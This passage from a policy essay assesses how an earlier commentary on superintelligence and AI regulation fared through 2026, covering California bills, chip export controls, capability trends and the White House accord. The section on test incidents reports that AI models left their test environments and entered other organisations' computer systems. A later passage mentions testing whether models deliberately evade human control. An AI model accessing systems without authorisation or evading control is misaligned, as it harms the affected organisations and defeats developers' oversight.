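California's governor, Gavin Newsom, considered both kinds of bill in September 2024. He signed two laws protecting performers from AI copies of their voices and likenesses, as GZERO Media notes in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, and they took effect in 2025. He also signed three laws on deepfakes in elections. Federal courts blocked two of these, one on free speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms.

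On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill AI safety advocates most wanted. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists its thresholds as $100 million in cost and 10²⁶ operations in training. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

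Newsom's reasons were close to O'Shaughnessy's. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulators should go by a model's cost and computing power or by its actual risks. He thought the bill would give people a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" in a statement released through the California State Senate.

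Newsom then asked a group of experts, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, as one of its three leaders, to advise on frontier models. The group recommended greater transparency, and exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who report such risks. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the shutdown requirement. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

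In California, narrow bills did better than broad ones, whether they addressed present or speculative harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, which addressed speculative harms, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that the bill burdened businesses using even harmless tools, much the same complaint he had made about SB 1047. The same day, he signed a narrower bill on present harms, which requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and users at risk of suicide.

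### Licences and chips

No American, British or EU law passed by the end of 2025 required a licence to train a model. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing body in September 2023, but Congress did not create one. Biden's order required developers to disclose information but not to get permission before training. The same is true of SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules, though the EU's rules also require developers to reduce risks. China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments and registration for many public chatbots, and in practice companies need official clearance before launch. That system began before O'Shaughnessy wrote, and China's main concern was controlling the content chatbots produce.

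Limits on chip exports to China, his other example of a serious downside, did become stricter for a time. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits. It added controls on advanced memory in December 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it announced worldwide rules that would have capped chip sales to most countries and required export licences for the most advanced closed AI models.

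Officials justified these steps by pointing to China's military, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, none of which depends on superintelligence. These may not have been their only reasons. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, and he defended the chip controls in the same interview. Such expectations may have made the administration more willing to accept the controls' drawbacks, as O'Shaughnessy feared.

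Trump's officials dropped the worldwide system in May 2025, before companies had to comply. They said it would stifle innovation and offend friendly countries. They had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share, and the Commerce Department adopted a policy of case-by-case approval in January 2026. Trump's officials argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A government convinced that superintelligence was imminent, and determined to reach it before China, would have been unlikely to allow China to buy better chips.

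### The turn of 2025

Political leaders' tone had changed by the next big summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers called it the AI "Action" Summit and gave more attention to work, public services and the environment, much as O'Shaughnessy had wanted at Bletchley. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. That same week the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

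Days later Britain changed the name of the institute Sunak had founded to test frontier models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre still had to test models for dangers to national security.

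Trump made a similar choice in his AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told officials to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the government's main guide to managing AI risk, but also to examine whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

Congress did act on one present harm with the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 and Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

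Three days after that signing, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI, as part of a large budget bill. The ban would have covered laws on both biased hiring software and catastrophic risk, and it was opposed by groups from both sides of the distraction argument and by 40 state attorneys general. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an order in December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, though the order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

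The people who cut protections against present harms in 2025 therefore mostly opposed rules on existential risk as well. They wanted faster growth and an advantage over China, and many also objected to civil rights rules as such. In his December order, Trump gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as his example of a bad state law, saying it might force AI models to give false answers.

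But testing AI for weapons and cyberattack risks survived the cuts in both Britain and the United States, while work on bias lost official support. O'Shaughnessy had warned that treating AI as a security matter would push civil rights aside, as happened under the British institute's new remit. The British government had by then moved away from Sunak's language of superintelligence, and the risks it still listed, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, were ones that ordinary security officials already understood.

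## AI progress and the return of superintelligence to policy in 2026

### The technical doubts three years on

Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up much better than others. He saw no guarantee that AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power, but it did. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

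Scale alone does not explain the rise. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This training rewards the model for reaching good answers, which strengthens the reasoning that led to them. Other companies soon did the same. O'Shaughnessy had inferred that further gains would need new technical breakthroughs. If this method counts as one, he was partly right about how progress would continue, but it arrived within a year of his commentary. The method uses a lot of computing power, so it is hard to separate its contribution from that of scale.

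Training models on problems with checkable answers also eased the shortage of data. Epoch AI's researchers projected in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This kind of training needs no new human writing, although suitable problems are easier to produce in mathematics and programming than in subjects where experts disagree.

O'Shaughnessy's worry about cost is harder to settle. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures Fortune published in October 2026. The Next Web reported the same month that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more than their businesses brought in. Investors remained enthusiastic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns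 day of accelerating ambition*, describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. O'Shaughnessy was wrong if he expected the money to run out by now, but the industry depends on investors even more than it did in 2023.

His claim that people do the central work in "AI discoveries" has held up worst. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science relied on, held that every 3-SAT algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The new algorithm refutes the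 hypothesis because its exponent grows more slowly than n, so its running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for any fixed c above zero.

Computer scientists had precisely defined 3-SAT decades earlier, so nobody had to reformulate it for AI, as scientists had done with the problems in O'Shaughnessy's examples. That precise definition also makes 3-SAT a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can check a theory in medicine or economics.

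### Karnofsky on limits that did not last

By then, Carnegie had published a contrasting article by Holden Karnofsky (2025), *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, which argued that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had. Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at Carnegie's California centre and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

He begins with tasks almost everyone finds easy. In 2010 the best AI system mislabelled 28.2% of the images in a standard test, compared with 5.1% for the better of two human annotators. AI overtook that annotator in 2015. It caught up with people at transcribing phone calls by 2017, and at resolving simple ambiguities in language by 2022.

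Harder tests challenged AI systems for less time. On GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 65%. An AI system scored 59.5% four months after the test appeared, and o1 beat the experts less than three months later. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced a set of competition problems, had predicted that existing methods would not reach human level without new breakthroughs. Scores soon rose sharply with only minor changes to how developers trained and set up their systems. O'Shaughnessy had relied on the same kind of prediction about reliability.

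Karnofsky accepts that a test can overstate AI's abilities. The image test used well-lit pictures with an obvious subject, and its human score came from two people. He also lists weaknesses that remained in January 2025. Models made up answers, and could lose marks on a maths problem when someone changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause. O'Shaughnessy had used the absence of driverless taxis as evidence, but they had "recently become a reality".

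The doubt about reliability has held up best. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie, wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026) that even the world's leading AI scientists did not know how to keep AI safe as it grew more powerful. In 2023 unreliability was a reason to doubt that superintelligence was near, but once models can do expert work it becomes a reason to worry about them, since a system can be very capable at some tasks and still do things nobody wanted.

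Karnofsky says the odds are good that AI will, at some point in the coming years, be able to do almost any task a human expert can do on a computer. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which he does not claim is coming. He disagrees with O'Shaughnessy about when to act, because waiting until scientists understand a risk rigorously could mean waiting until the danger is too high. He points to "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance to take specific precautions if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. These commitments supply the test for evidence that O'Shaughnessy's closing advice lacked, but someone still has to choose the right warning signs and test for them in time.

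### Fast progress and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in April 2025 that better models need not change society quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is probably the best developed version of O'Shaughnessy's view. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

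They treat inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and people deciding to adopt those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve fast. They expect people's work to increasingly involve controlling AI, and control to stay mainly with people and organisations. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

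The test scores and the 3-SAT result concern methods, so they don't undermine this argument. It also gives a reason to avoid drastic measures even under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, by deepening problems such as inequality. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. But they describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who agrees with them about the median can still want protection against a much worse case, as Price's argument about low-probability disasters would suggest.

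Their speed limits also apply less well to accidents, because a developer can lose control of a model during testing, before any customer has adopted it.

Later critics have been blunter. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responds to Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He flatly denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence, but accepts that companies can do damage by trying, which gives governments a reason to watch them even if he is right. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* repeats the distraction claim, warning that apocalyptic stories could drown out more sober debate, and argues that AI is more likely to help with existential threats than to cause one. Even if that is true, a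 technology that reduces some risks can create others that governments would still have to deal with.

### From the test incidents to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. That day's list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The most prominent warnings in 2023 had come instead from chief executives and senior scientists.

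Over the summer and early autumn, companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic and notes others at Meta and OpenAI. Unauthorised access to computers is a familiar, present harm, and these cases did not require superintelligence. But the AI safety side had long warned about models that act outside their developers' intentions, so the incidents fit both of O'Shaughnessy's categories, evolutionary challenges and speculative ones.

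President Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The word therefore returned to American policy, but in Trump's usage it covers every AI system, so its appearance in an official document is no longer evidence that anyone is worried about a machine that surpasses humanity.

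The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed dates for them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
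| Internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' promise about board meetings is also only an aim, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that its text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

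### Who signed and what the accord covers

O'Shaughnessy feared that urgency about superintelligence would shut civil society out of decisions, and the accord was made without it. Apart from Trump, everyone who signed the accord ran or helped run a technology company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign.

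The White House task force on AI, which is in charge of carrying it out, also fits the pattern. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The government's testers may also have lost some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is now also named after "super intelligence", were asked to report informally to a White House office.

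Fear of superintelligence does not explain the guest list very well, though. Trump wanted the industry to regulate itself and keep building, and the companies had the money and access to set their own terms. A wider gathering in New Delhi in February did not produce stronger rules either. There, 86 countries signed a declaration on trustworthy AI, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

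The accord does better on products already in use than the White House commitments of July 2023, whose testing promises left them out. It covers frontier models in training and in deployment, so it includes the newest products on sale. But the dangers Mascellino reports are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems without authorization. That list omits biased decisions, privacy and job losses, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without checking whether its chatbot treats customers fairly.

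### What stricter measures would cost

The accord will cost the companies little. Other 2026 proposals would cost much more, so they are a better test of O'Shaughnessy's warning about expensive policies.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. A broad list of precursors would ban useful products because of a danger they may never pose, while a narrow list might let a developer pass the last safe point without meeting the definition.

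The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants an international treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that the treaty cover any cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI. Two standard servers hold that many, so the rules would reach universities and small companies, though few households. An executive council would approve inspections and set policy by unanimous consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The plan therefore raises two of O'Shaughnessy's concerns, that regulation would heavily burden small developers and that it would exclude less powerful countries. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it wants to stop anyone from training a superintelligence, and someone who shares its estimate of the danger could find them reasonable.

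Amodei's proposals lie between the accord and a ban, and he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

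Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork that might put a smaller rival out of business. O'Shaughnessy made the same objection to licensing in 2023, and the power to block training would work much like a licence if companies had to satisfy the government before they began. But the delay would also apply to Anthropic, and would most affect the companies closest to the frontier. The objection to industry influence applies at least as much to the September accord, which Sacks had welcomed. By Stan's account, the head of one regulated company drafted the accord, and it left the companies to police themselves.

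After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan suggests using the talks for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and they share some methods. They might compare tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Sheehan would welcome a binding treaty, but his approach does not depend on one. He opposes loosening export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises on safety, because half-hearted promises would not make AI safer.

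Sheehan treats loss of human control as a practical subject for diplomats, whereas O'Shaughnessy placed superintelligence close to science fiction. Carnegie prints the same notice under both pieces, and under Karnofsky's, that authors speak for themselves, so the difference does not mean Carnegie has changed its position.

### Jobs, children's chatbots and privacy

Present harms still received attention in 2026, but the response was patchy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so there may be other causes. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), agreed in North Carolina on 2 September, says that AI will have implications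 for the workforce, but its opening is mainly about productivity and growth.

Governments went further on chatbots for children. California's safeguards for companion chatbots took effect on 1 January. China now also has strict rules for such chatbots, and Sheehan argues that its regulation has not dramatically slowed innovation. China was also developing safeguards for AI agents, which suggests that a government can deal with one kind of risk without neglecting the other. China's system relies on state power over companies and speech, which Sheehan does not want the United States to copy.

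Character.AI's bankruptcy raised issues of both children's safety and privacy. The companion chatbot company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It announced the bankruptcy in October, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, which they could do without a new AI law. When a buyer won the auction in early December, the company said user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval.
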